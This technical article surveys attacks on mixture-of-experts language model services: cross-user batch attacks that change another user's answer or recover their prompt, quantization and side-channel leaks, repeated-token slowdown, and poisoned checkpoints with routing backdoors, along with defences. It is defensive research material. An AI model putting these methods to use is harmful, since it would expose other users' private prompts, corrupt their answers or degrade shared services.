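Busy AI services put requests from different users into one batch, because a GPU can apply the same weights to many inputs in little more time than it needs for one. Each user expects the other requests in the batch to have no effect on theirs. In a model without experts, they have almost no effect. In an MoE model, the effect depends on the routing rule, and two Google DeepMind studies from 2024 exploited it. Hayes and colleagues changed the answer to another user's question, and Yona and colleagues recovered the text of another user's prompt. Both teams had to modify the model before they could attack it.

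### Filling an expert before another user's tokens reach it

The first attack requires a limit on how many tokens each expert can take. For example, a batch might contain two inputs of two tokens each, and a layer might have two experts with room for two tokens each. The software assigns tokens in batch order, so if all four tokens score highest for the first expert, the first input's tokens fill it and the second input's tokens can't go there. If the first input's tokens had gone to the other expert, both of the second input's tokens would have gone to the first expert. The first input can therefore change how the model processes the second, even though the second input's text stays the same.

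Coming first in the batch only partly protects an input. The software handles all first choices before any second choices, so a later input's first choices can fill an expert that was an earlier input's second choice.

Hayes and colleagues tried this on Mixtral-8x7B. The released model has no capacity limit and was not vulnerable, so they added a limit of 38 tokens per expert. The batch held eight inputs of 12 tokens each, or 96 tokens in total. The attacker controlled the first seven, and the last was a request to solve 1+1. Before the attack, the model gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. The gap was small for such an easy question, probably because this was the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

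The attack was a random search. In each round it replaced some of the attacker's tokens at random and kept the change if the wrong answer came closer to being the model's top choice. At the start, 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the target's filled the 38 places of one expert. By round 60 the attacker's tokens had taken all 38. Losing that one place, together with the routing changes that followed in later layers, was enough to make "1" the most likely answer. The attacker needed the model's output scores but not its weights.

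The researchers then repeated the search with different limits:

| Capacity slack | Places per expert, for 96 tokens | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 | Yes |
| 1.6 | 38 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 48 | No |
| 2.4 | 58 | No |
| 3.2 | 77 | No |
| 4.0 | 96 | No |

At a slack of 4, every expert has room for the whole batch, so nothing can overflow. The attack's failures at slacks of 2.0 to 3.2 are weaker evidence of safety because they come from one prompt and a crude search. Hayes and colleagues expect a search that uses gradients to do better.

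The attacker's inputs had some effect on questions they weren't designed for. Of the answers to two other arithmetic prompts, one became wrong and the other stayed correct, but its probability fell by 1.5 percentage points. In a separate experiment, the attacker could see inside the model and tried to block one chosen expert in the first MoE layer, with a limit of 20 tokens. Six of the target's 12 tokens initially used that expert, and after 28 rounds none did. This shows control over selection more directly than the changed answer does, because the attacker targeted the expert itself.

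### How a tie reveals a token

Yona and colleagues attacked expert-choice routing, which gives an expert's places to the highest-scoring tokens rather than the earliest ones. The attack uses the competition for places to test guesses about what the victim wrote.

Suppose that an expert has one place left and two tokens could take it. One is an unknown token from the victim, with a score of 0.70, and the other is the attacker's guess. The attacker submits the batch twice, once with the guess ahead of the victim's message and once behind it:

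| Score of the guess | Guess comes first | Guess comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Selected | Selected |
| 0.65 | Not selected | Not selected |
| 0.70 (a tie) | Selected | Not selected |

Order matters only when scores tie. Two copies of the same token that follow the same text have the same hidden state and so the same score, while different tokens rarely tie. If the expert selects the guess in the first order but not in the second, the guess is almost certainly right. The attacker can detect this from the model's output for the guess, without seeing the victim's output.

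An attacker who suspects the whole message can confirm it with two queries. Otherwise the attack recovers the message one token at a time, adding each confirmed token to the known beginning. The attacker fills the rest of the batch with tokens that leave exactly one place open, but doesn't know where the victim's token will rank. The number of queries grows with V · M² for a vocabulary of V tokens and a message of M tokens, because each token in the message may need V guesses at up to M positions.

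In the test, the attack fully recovered 996 of 1,000 secret words and 4,833 of 4,838 tokens, with about 100 queries to the target model per token. Those numbers depend on a setting that was very favourable to the attacker:

- The model was the first two layers of Mixtral, converted to expert-choice routing.
- The attacker had a copy of the weights.
- The attacker controlled where every input went in the batch and could run the victim's message again in every query.
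- The secrets were common English words, split into single letters, so each guess had only 27 options (the lowercase letters and a space).
- The researchers rounded the router's probabilities to five decimal places to create ties.

The number of layers matters because a token dropped in one layer also changes the layers after it, so several routing patterns could explain the same output. The attacker tells them apart by computing the possible patterns on the local copy. The two-layer model has eight experts per layer, which allows 2¹⁶, or 65,536, patterns for one token. Yona and colleagues checked only those that differed from an estimate in at most four places, which leaves about 2,500. The full Mixtral has 256 experts across its layers, and 2²⁵⁶ patterns are too many to enumerate. They suggest that attacking the last MoE layer might avoid this search.

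Using Mixtral's real vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would also multiply the number of possible guesses by almost 1,200, although a language model could reduce the number tried by proposing likely words first. The rounding is a more serious limitation, because without it small numerical differences might separate two copies of the same token and hide the tie. The attack also relied on how one version of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, ordered tied items on a GPU; the order was inconsistent on a CPU. Yona and colleagues conclude that the attack is infeasible against real systems in its current form.

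### How close current services come

The shared batch is the only routine condition in these two attacks. An outside user can't normally choose which requests run alongside theirs, or in what order, and can't make a stranger send the same private message hundreds of times. The routing rules are also uncommon in deployed language models. Expert choice is poorly suited to left-to-right generation, and He, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Capacity-Aware Inference* that existing MoE models often run without dropping any tokens.

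However, developers have a reason to make users' requests depend on each other again, because doing so can speed up inference. He et al. propose capacity limits during inference so that one busy expert doesn't delay the rest. In OLMoE, a small open model, the busiest expert handled more than seven times the average load. Adding a limit sped up the MoE layers by 30% and lowered performance by 0.9%.

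The choice of which tokens to drop makes a large difference even without an attacker. With a slack of 2, dropping the latest tokens in the batch lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 64.0% to 60.8%, while dropping the tokens with the lowest router scores left it at 64.0%. Dropping by score also blocks the attack by Hayes and colleagues as they carried it out, because a token's position no longer matters. But tokens from different users still compete for the same expert, so an attacker whose tokens score higher could still push out a victim's tokens, now from anywhere in the batch.

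Other methods save time by letting users share experts. When a model generates text with a moderate batch size, the server spends most of its MoE-layer time loading expert weights from memory. If each token uses 8 of 128 experts and routing is even, 16 tokens need about 82 different experts. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets each token keep its first few choices and fills its remaining places only with experts that the server must already load for other tokens in the batch. This cut the delay in the MoE layers by 39% for Qwen3-30B and 15% for Qwen3-235B, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

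With this kind of routing, the quality of one user's answer can depend heavily on the other users in the batch. Qwen3-235B scored 5.7% on a programming benchmark when each token had only its three guaranteed experts, and 63.4% when tokens could also use experts loaded for others. With five guaranteed experts, the scores were 53.5% and 66.1%, so a larger guarantee makes quality depend much less on the other users.

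An attacker can't take shared experts away from a victim in this scheme, because an extra token can only add to the set that the server loads. But the attacker's own output carries some information about which experts other users needed. *BASE* (2026) limits the server to a fixed number of experts per batch, so an attacker's tokens might use up places that a victim needs. *XShare* (2026) also selects experts for the batch as a whole. The two DeepMind attacks predate all three methods, and how much an attacker could gain from these methods is an open question.

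### A leak through shared rounding

The most practical leak between users so far doesn't involve a router. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, found it in dynamic quantization, which saves time and memory by rounding activations to a small set of values while the model runs. In the 8-bit version, the software calculates the spacing between these values from the smallest and largest activations:

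step = (largest activation − smallest activation) / 255

Some software calculates one rounding step for the whole batch, so the user with the largest activations sets the precision for everyone. If one user's activations run from −1 to 1, they need a step of only about 0.008. If another user's activations run from −10 to 10, the shared step becomes about 0.08, and the first user's activations are rounded ten times as coarsely. A large activation in one request therefore changes the result of another, even though it isn't picked in any top-k selection.

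The change is small, but an attacker can look for it in the probabilities the model returns for the attacker's own text. With a copy of the model, the attacker can then try possible victim tokens until one reproduces the change. The victim has to send the message only once, which removes one of the least realistic conditions of the earlier attack.

In runs that finished within four hours, Foerster and colleagues recovered 99.6 to 100% of the secret text's tokens from three small language models, the largest with 135 million parameters. Most or all runs finished when the secret text resembled the model's training data, but only 12 of 100 finished when the model was trained on children's stories and the secret text came from an encyclopedia.

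The experiments used batches of two, and a production service would add noise. The attack relies on finding a match to within one part in a million. The researchers sent the same prompt to a commercial service 20 times with the temperature set to zero, which should make the output repeatable, but the reported probabilities still varied.

*Quantamination* lists the vulnerable setting, batch-wide scaling, as the default in one 8-bit mode of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and in the dynamic quantization tools of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. SGLang, another serving program, offers it as an option. Calculating a separate step for each token removes the leak. It is also more accurate and can be faster on modern GPUs.

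### Backdoors that copy data between users

Someone who can edit a model file before a service loads it can create a much more reliable leak. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) added a few operations to a model's computation graph, the list of steps the model carries out. When a request contains a secret trigger, these operations copy data from one user's place in the batch to another's. The attacker can receive or replace the victim's output every time the trigger activates. The attack works in ordinary transformers as well as MoE models.

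Copying outputs doesn't reveal the victim's prompt, so Küchler and colleagues used a different backdoor that pushes the model's internal state towards repeating the user's question before answering it. At the best layer, this succeeded on 88 to 100% of test texts in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 5 to 8% for the unmodified models. The attacker can't choose whose requests share the batch, so they consider attacks on random users more likely than attacks on a particular person.

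They also built a checker that can prove that a model file keeps users' data separate. It gives each user in a batch a number and traces which users' data could have influenced each value in the model. To save memory, it stores only the lowest and highest user numbers for each value. A value that depends only on user 3 has the pair (3, 3). If the model combines it with data from user 5, the pair becomes (3, 5), and no later operation can make the two numbers equal. If an output has two different numbers, one user may be able to affect another.

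The researchers ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved that 361 were free of leaks, found leaks in 269, and did neither for the other 1,050. All the leaks it found were caused by dynamic quantization with a batch-wide scale. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check, and an operator has to check each model only once.

A proof covers only the input sizes the checker examined, so it could miss a backdoor that depends on batch size unless operators check every size they use. The checker also requires the size of every intermediate result to be known in advance. That may exclude many MoE models, in which the number of tokens sent to each expert changes with the input.

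### Defences and their costs

Removing the capacity limit stops the overflow attack completely, because one user's tokens can no longer displace another's. However, a popular expert can then delay the rest of the system, which makes the service easier to slow down.

A larger limit makes overflow less likely, but ruling it out requires room for the whole batch in every expert. By the capacity formula, this takes a slack equal to the number of experts divided by k, which is 4 for Mixtral, 16 for Qwen3-235B and 48 for Kimi K2. A server that reserved this much space for Kimi K2 would leave about 98% of it empty.

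Randomising the batch order takes little computation, and it defeated the random search in tests by Hayes and colleagues. With eight inputs, the target would come last only one time in eight. For sensitive requests, they suggest running the model twice with different orders and comparing the answers, which doubles the computation. Their attack also failed when the router chose experts at random in proportion to their probabilities, but this sends some tokens to experts with lower probabilities. They say these measures make attacks harder but don't guarantee protection.

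Random order is probably a weaker defence against the tie attack. Yona and colleagues expect randomness to disrupt their method, which depends on careful control of the batch. But if only the order is random, a tied guess will get the last place in about half of the queries, while any other guess will get it either always or never. An attacker who can repeat the query could tell these apart, because a tied guess has only a 1 in 16 chance of giving the same result in all of five queries. Randomness that also changes the scores or the number of places would be harder to average out.

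Both attacks are prevented if tokens compete only with others from the same user's input. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) gives each text a budget of experts for which its tokens compete. This method beat the usual routing in every setting the paper compared. The paper also warns that selecting across users risks leaking information.

With expert choice, models train slightly worse when tokens compete only with others from the same text. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models whose experts chose from pools of different sizes. The training loss, where lower is better, was 2.874 with pools of 2,000 tokens, about one text, and 2.840 with pools of 512,000 tokens, drawn from many texts.

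Their own method avoids this trade-off by replacing the competition with a fixed threshold. During training, each expert keeps a running estimate of the score a token needs to rank within the share of tokens that the expert usually accepts. In use, the expert accepts any token above that threshold, so other users' tokens don't affect the choice. The method's validation loss was 2.844, compared with 2.843 for the model with the largest pool and 2.893 for plain token-choice routing. The number of tokens per expert varies from batch to batch, so the researchers kept a capacity limit in their experiments to avoid running out of GPU memory. A service that did the same could bring back the overflow problem.

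Even when routing treats users separately, the batch can affect results through rounding errors. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size changes the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which changes these errors. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes an optional mode that makes results independent of batch size and order. The mode supports several MoE models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, but it is still in beta and may reduce speed.

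This mode makes the arithmetic consistent but doesn't change a routing rule that compares users' tokens. Combined with expert choice, it could help an attacker, because two copies of the same token would get exactly the same score. Yona and colleagues had to use rounding to achieve this.

### Sharing a GPU without sharing a batch

Expert selections can also reveal a user's text to someone outside the batch. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to reconstruct text from a record of which experts each token used. For gpt-oss-20b, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. The model picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, which allows 35,960 combinations per layer. The study assumes the attacker has a complete record, which might come from server logs or from a machine that runs part of the model. Nuriyev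 and Kulp therefore advise operators to protect routing records as carefully as the text.

In *SparLeak*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar record for sparse attention without access to the model's internal data. Sparse attention reads only selected tokens from the key-value cache, so the parts of GPU memory that it uses depend on the text. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same GPU. The program can't read the victim's memory, but delays in its own memory accesses reveal roughly which regions the model is using. A classifier trained on known examples then turns these patterns into guesses about the text.

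Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attack identified attributes of a user's question, such as the illness it concerned, with 90.9% accuracy on average. It also recovered 87.3% of the tokens in the model's replies. The attacker must target a service that puts the same known instructions before every request, and must collect training examples for that model and configuration. The classifier chose reply tokens from a list prepared for each task, which is much easier than choosing from the full vocabulary.

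Chen and colleagues tested a defence that randomly replaces some of the tokens that attention selects. Replacing 30% of the selected tokens lowered the attack's success rate on LLaMA3-8B from 90.1% to 72.7%, but the model's score on ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference answer, fell from 0.48 to 0.16. Giving each customer a separate GPU, or dividing the GPU's caches between customers, would block the observation without changing what the model reads. Separate GPUs cost more, and dividing the caches needs support from the hardware or the software that manages it.

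## Slowing a service with repeated tokens

If experts have no capacity limit, one user's tokens can't push another's out of an expert, but they can delay every user. In *RepetitionCurse*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) caused such delays with prompts that repeat a single token. This is a denial-of-service attack, which aims only to make the service slow or unavailable for others. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model or control over the order of the batch.

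The attack targets prefill, the stage in which the model processes the whole prompt before generating a reply. An MoE layer may process thousands of tokens at once during prefill. A slow prefill raises the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply.

### Why the copies share experts

A router chooses experts from a token's hidden state, so it spreads tokens over many experts only if their hidden states differ. Huang and colleagues measure this variety at each layer as the average squared distance between the hidden states h₁ to h_N and their mean h̄:

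D = (1/N) · Σ |hᵢ − h̄|²

If D is zero, all the tokens get the same router scores and go to the same k experts. Finding the prompt with the lowest possible D would require access to the model's weights, but repeating one token gets close to that minimum without any search.

Copies of a token could still end up with different hidden states, because each has a different number of tokens before it. Yona and colleagues prove that this difference fades as the number of copies grows, and that the last copy's representation converges to that of the token on its own. Position has little effect because common position encodings change only the weights attention uses to average the tokens, and nearly all of those tokens are identical. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, which encode position differently. With repeated tokens, the size and variance of the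 hidden states became nearly uniform across positions.

The hidden states don't have to match exactly, because a small difference changes the choice of experts only near a tie.

None of this requires large activations, since scaling up a hidden state doesn't favour any expert in a router without biases. Yona and colleagues found that unusually large hidden states appeared only after about 450 copies of a token, even in the most sensitive model, whereas Huang and colleagues found that routing was similarly concentrated at every prompt length from 100 to 16,384 tokens in Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The concentration persisted after system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) of up to 5,000 tokens.

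In the first few layers of the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed hash function picks the experts from the token's identity alone. Repeated tokens therefore always go to the same experts in those layers, regardless of their hidden states. Training slightly penalizes extreme imbalance within a single text, but the penalty can't change the fixed hash.

### The theoretical maximum

Sending every token to the same experts causes a delay only if some of those experts share a GPU or there are more GPUs than chosen experts. Suppose that a layer's experts are spread evenly over G GPUs, with E_d experts on each. A token can use at most min(k, E_d) experts on one GPU, while an even split would give each GPU k/G of the token's k expert assignments. The theoretical maximum imbalance is the ratio of the two:

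maximum imbalance = min(k, E_d) / (k / G)

Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts and uses two per token. On eight GPUs, each GPU holds one expert, so the busiest GPU can have at most 1 / (2/8) = 4 times the average load. At that maximum, two GPUs process every token while the other six wait. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of its 128 experts per token. On 32 GPUs, each GPU holds four experts, so the maximum is 4 / (8/32) = 16 times the average load.

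The attacker can't be sure of reaching this maximum. All copies go to the same experts, but the attacker doesn't choose those experts or know which GPUs hold them. For example, when Mixtral runs on two GPUs, the two chosen experts in a layer may be on different GPUs, which splits the work evenly. Someone who publishes a poisoned checkpoint can choose the experts in advance, as in *Trigger the Straggler*.

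### The laboratory tests

Huang and colleagues tested 13 models served with vLLM on 2 to 32 GPUs, although not every model could run on 16 or 32. They took 2,048 real user requests of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and replaced none, half or all of them with attack prompts. Each batch held 16,384 tokens. The table gives the time to first token as a multiple of its normal value, first with half of the requests hostile and then with all of them:

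| Model | Experts per token | 2 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 1.07 / 1.23 | 1.61 / 2.48 | – |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1 of 16 | 1.03 / 1.08 | 1.50 / 1.91 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 128 | 1.01 / 1.04 | 1.07 / 1.22 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 1.07 / 1.14 | 1.12 / 1.22 | 1.53 / 2.15 |
| Kimi-Linear-Instruct | 8 of 256 | 1.01 / 1.08 | 1.10 / 1.28 | 1.32 / 1.63 |

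The first number in each pair is the delay for an ordinary user whose request shares a batch with the attack. When every request is hostile, the delay instead affects ordinary users waiting for the next batch. On eight GPUs, the increase ranged from 7 to 65% across all 13 models when half of the requests were hostile, and from 20 to 148% when all were.

Half of a busy service's traffic is a lot for an attacker to supply, and the effect of a much smaller share is unknown. But the attack does slow other users' requests, which some better-known attacks barely do. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that make a model write extremely long replies. Even when these made up 50 to 75% of requests, other users' time to first token rose by only 3 to 5.7%. Serving software admits new requests at every step, so a long reply occupies one place in the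 batch without holding up the rest. The software can't protect users from an overloaded GPU this way, because no token in the batch can reach the next layer until that GPU finishes. Wang and colleagues' own attack, which fills the server's memory instead, increased time to first token by a factor of 20 or more.

### Why the delay is smaller than the maximum

The measured increases of 2.48 for Mixtral and 2.15 for Qwen3-30B-A3B are far below the theoretical 4 and 16. For Qwen, most of the gap comes from how the chosen experts are spread across GPUs. If eight of 128 experts are picked at random, the chance that they include all four experts on some GPU is about 1 in 5,000 per layer. The busiest GPU usually holds one or two of the eight, which gives an average imbalance of about 6.

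Huang and colleagues' data support this estimate. They report a bottleneck score, the share of tokens that the average expert on the busiest GPU receives. Multiplying this score by the number of experts and dividing by k gives an imbalance. The comparison is approximate because the table uses their scores for a placement based on ordinary traffic, while the timing tests placed experts in numerical order. Every request in the two timing columns is hostile.

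| Setting | Maximum imbalance | Imbalance implied by the score | Increase in expert computation time | Increase in time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, 8 GPUs | 4 | close to 4 | 2.68× | 2.48× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 GPUs | 8 | 2.4 | 1.89× | 1.22× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16 GPUs | 16 | 4.0 | 2.59× | 1.76× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 32 GPUs | 16 | 6.1 | 3.22× | 2.15× |

Placement can't explain the gap for Mixtral, because with one expert per GPU the attack nearly always reaches the maximum. The gap arises partly because the formula compares the attack with a perfectly even load, while the tests compare it with ordinary traffic, which is already uneven. He and colleagues found that the busiest expert in Mixtral can receive well above the average load, though less than three times the average. If ordinary traffic gave the busiest GPU 1.5 times its even share, an attack that raised this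 to 4 times would multiply its work by only about 2.7.

GPUs also handle large blocks of work more efficiently than small ones, so four times as many tokens take less than four times as long. Finally, the time to first token includes attention and other steps that routing doesn't affect, so it rises less than the expert computation time in every row.

### Missed response targets

Many services promise that a certain share of requests, often 99%, will get a first token within a set time. Huang and colleagues report that their attack on eight GPUs would lower this share to between 98.6% and 86.4%. These numbers are projections, since nobody counted late replies. The calculation assumes that delays follow a log-normal distribution, that exactly 99% of requests were on time before the attack, and that the attack multiplies every delay by the same factor r:

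share on time = Φ(2.326 − ln r / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ describes how widely the delays vary. Two records of real requests give σ = 0.74 and σ = 1.65. For r = 2.48, the result is 86.4% with the first value and 96.2% with the second. For r = 1.22, it is 98.0% and 98.6%. The reported range therefore reflects differences between workloads as well as between models.

Both values of r come from tests in which every request was hostile. When half the requests were hostile, r for Mixtral was 1.61, and the same formula then gives about 95% for the less variable workload. The projection could also be too optimistic, because it leaves out queues. A service that normally runs at 70% of its capacity would keep falling further behind if every batch took 1.61 times as long.

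### Timing commercial services

Huang and colleagues also sent prompts to commercial services, spaced about a minute apart to avoid disrupting them. For each model they compared 100 attack prompts with 100 normal ones, all 20,000 tokens long, and asked for a single token in reply. They report increases of 1.5 to 4.7 times, but these are the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals. The ratios of the average delays are higher:

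| Model | Highest laboratory increase | Commercial service, ratio of averages | Commercial service, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Linear-Instruct | 1.63 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 2.08 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.48 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.20 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.22 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.15 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.91 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

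For five of the seven models, even the lower bound exceeds the highest laboratory result. This is surprising because the laboratory batches contained only attack prompts. The services may have used more GPUs, which could explain some of the difference for models with many experts. More GPUs can't explain it for Mixtral, whose average delay rose by a factor of 4.9 even though its imbalance never exceeds 4 with any number of GPUs. Random variation could explain the excess over 4, since the lower bound is 3.1, or something other than routing may have added to the delay.

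Someone outside the service sees only the total delay, which could have several causes. A provider might check unusual prompts more closely, send them to different machines or reuse stored work for normal text. Sending the same prompts to a dense model, which has no router, at the same provider would help to separate these causes, but Huang and colleagues report no such comparison. Their results show that repetitive prompts were slower on these services, but are weak evidence that overloaded experts were the reason.

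### Moving the vulnerable experts

An operator can look for the experts that attract repeated tokens and put them on different GPUs. Huang and colleagues repeated every token in the vocabulary and counted how many sent more than 90% of the prompt to each expert. In the middle layers, a few experts attracted most of the tokens. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the effective number of such experts in these layers was close to eight, so almost any repeated token led to the same eight experts, which makes the attack predictable and easier to defend against.

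In simulations, separating these experts reduced the concentration on the busiest GPU by 36.7% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 GPUs. It had no effect for Llama-4-Scout on four GPUs because that model uses one expert per token, and moving that expert changes only which GPU gets all the work.

Placement can't do better than putting each chosen expert on its own GPU. With more GPUs than chosen experts, some GPUs still have nothing to do, and the imbalance can't fall below G/k. The next table converts the scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B into imbalances and compares this defence with periodic rebalancing, which moves experts according to recent traffic:

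| GPUs | Rebalanced on ordinary traffic | Rebalanced after seeing the attack | Vulnerable experts separated | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 32 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 64 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8 |

Separating the vulnerable experts nearly achieves the lowest possible imbalance for every number of GPUs, which removes most of the problem on eight GPUs but hardly helps on 64. Periodic rebalancing does worse because it separates the experts that are busy in ordinary traffic, which may not be the ones that repeated tokens use. Including attack prompts in the traffic it learns from improved the result only slightly. Rebalancing also happens only every few minutes.

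Using fewer GPUs per group lowers the maximum imbalance, and Huang and colleagues recommend it until better balancing is available. Qwen3-30B-A3B's worst delay was 2.15 times normal on 32 GPUs and 1.22 times on eight. But the largest models need many GPUs just to hold their weights, and DeepSeek used groups of 32 for DeepSeek-V3's prefill.

### Sharing the work within a batch

Copying a busy expert to several GPUs avoids the G/k limit, because the copies can divide its tokens. *CRAFT* (2026) notes that moving experts is not enough when a few of them dominate the load, and that copying them helps further. How well the service is protected then depends on how many copies there are and how the work is divided between them. By default, vLLM picks a copy according to the token's position, and SGLang picks one at random. Li and colleagues point out that neither method accounts for the current load.

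LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes an option that counts the tokens in each batch and calculates how best to divide them among existing copies of the experts. It raised throughput by 0.8 to 7.3% on ordinary traffic. Without spare copies, the calculation lowered throughput by 1.0 to 1.6%. The option would therefore not protect against an attack that overloads experts without copies.

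Creating copies during the batch removes this weakness. *ISER-MoE* (2026) is designed to copy a few of each GPU's busiest experts to less busy GPUs. In ordinary traffic, the four busiest of a layer's 384 experts received 13% of the work on average, and copying the four busiest experts on the most loaded GPU would remove that GPU's excess load in 59 of 61 layers. Repeated tokens are a harder case because a handful of experts receive nearly all the work. According to *ReaLB* (2026), making the copies can take as much time as it saves.

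The closest match to this attack is the method in *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2026). When a GPU has more than its share of tokens, the software sends the excess to the least busy GPUs, along with the expert weights needed to process those tokens. It drops no tokens and doesn't change the model's calculations. Nguyen and colleagues simulated batches with up to 95% of the tokens going to a single expert. Standard serving was up to 4.6 times slower than with balanced traffic, and its peak memory use on one GPU grew up to fourfold, enough to crash a GPU without memory to spare. Their method was up to 6.1 times faster than standard serving under the most extreme imbalance and kept memory use nearly constant.

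Nguyen and colleagues didn't test an attack, but their simulated traffic is at least as concentrated as the traffic that repeated tokens produce. Moving weights is worthwhile mainly for large batches, which are typical of prefill. The method is therefore the most promising defence here, provided the network between the GPUs is fast enough.

### Filtering repetitive prompts

Repetitive text is easy for a language model to predict, so it has low perplexity. Using Llama-3-8B, Huang and colleagues measured perplexities between 1.1 and 2.0 for attack prompts of 50 to 8,192 tokens, compared with 3.8 to 11.8 for code and 9.4 to 76.4 for ordinary text. They reject filtering prompts by perplexity because it might block legitimate code and because running a second model on every request adds delay.

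The first objection seems too strong, since the attack prompts scored well below code at every length. But those scores are averages, and an individual log file or table of zeros might look much like an attack. A filter could avoid the second problem by counting the different tokens in a prompt. The greater weakness is that an attacker can vary the tokens, for example by mixing some that the first attention layer treats alike. A filter that checks only for exact repetition would miss such a mixture, though whether the mixture would also concentrate routing is untested.

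### Capacity limits and competition between users

A capacity limit on each expert directly bounds the delay. The capacity-aware inference method of He and colleagues drops the lowest-scoring tokens when an expert is full. With a slack of 1.5, it made Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct 1.87 times faster on ordinary traffic and lowered its average benchmark score from 74.3% to 73.8%. A variant that also lets tokens use other experts on the same GPU made the model 1.85 times faster, with a score of 74.5%.

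During an attack, the limit protects speed but makes users compete for places again. He and colleagues apply the limit separately to the tokens that start on each GPU, so only inputs handled by the same GPU compete. Suppose one GPU has 1,000 tokens, half from an ordinary user and half copies of one token from an attacker. The model has eight experts and k = 2, so a slack of 1.5 gives each expert 375 places. The router picks experts A and B for all 500 copies. It spreads the user's tokens evenly, picking each expert for 125 of them. A and B therefore each have 625 tokens competing for 375 places.

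The copies all have nearly the same score for expert A, and that score decides who loses:

- If it is lower than the scores of the user's tokens, the expert keeps all 125 of them and drops 250 copies. The user loses nothing.
- If it is higher, the copies fill every place, and the user loses all 125. If the same happens at expert B, the user loses a quarter of all their expert assignments.

An attack meant to slow the service can thus also lower the quality of another user's answer, much as displacing tokens in a shared batch does. Nobody has compared the router scores of repeated tokens with those of ordinary ones. In the variant that offers other experts on the same GPU, displaced tokens might still be processed, but by an expert that suits them less well.

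He and colleagues also tested a limit on the total load of each GPU instead of each expert. On Qwen3-MoE, it was faster than the per-expert limit (1.31 times the normal speed compared with 1.23) and more accurate (74.8% compared with 73.9%). But an attacker's tokens for one expert might then displace a user's tokens for any expert on that GPU, not only for the same expert.

Applying the limit to each request separately would prevent this. In the example, each request would get about 188 places per expert. The user needs only 125, so the server would drop only the attacker's excess copies. Experts A and B would each process about 313 tokens, or 1.25 times the average. However, legitimate requests with repetitive content, such as long tables, would also lose some tokens, even when the server had room for them.

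## Poisoned checkpoints that redirect routing

Before publishing a checkpoint, an attacker can modify its weights, and sometimes the code that runs them, so that a secret trigger produces the behaviour they want. Public sites such as Hugging Face host many fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose, so changed weights are normal and an operator may see no reason to distrust them.

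Researchers have built four backdoors of this kind for MoE models. *BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) hides one in experts that a model rarely uses for a given task. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents BadSwitch, which targets the experts that react most strongly to the trigger. Load Hijack, the attack in *Trigger the Straggler*, changes only the router and slows the service instead of changing its answers. *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor for image classifiers that becomes active only in large batches.

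| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the trigger does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMoE | Two experts in one layer, and the attention weights | Activates the two altered experts through the existing router | 98–100% success on five of six tasks |
| BadSwitch | The model's weights, and the routing rule for triggered inputs | Limits routing to a chosen group of experts | 90–100% success in classification, 53–100% in text generation |
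| Load Hijack | Router weights only | Sends most tokens to experts on one GPU | 92.3–95.6% of assignments go to the target experts |
| Capacity Overflow | Weights in two parts of the model, and the code that drops tokens | Changes the predicted class of an image, but only in large batches | 76–87% success at batch size 128, under 9% at 32 or below |

### Why sparse models offer hiding places

If the router doesn't select an expert for a token, that expert contributes nothing to the result, however much an attacker has changed it. Wang and colleagues write the direct effect of altered experts on a layer's output as

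change in output = Σ αᵢ · Δᵢ, summed over the altered experts that the router selects

where αᵢ is the weight that the router gives to expert i and Δᵢ is the change in that expert's own output. An altered expert with a weight of 0.28 passes on 28% of its change.

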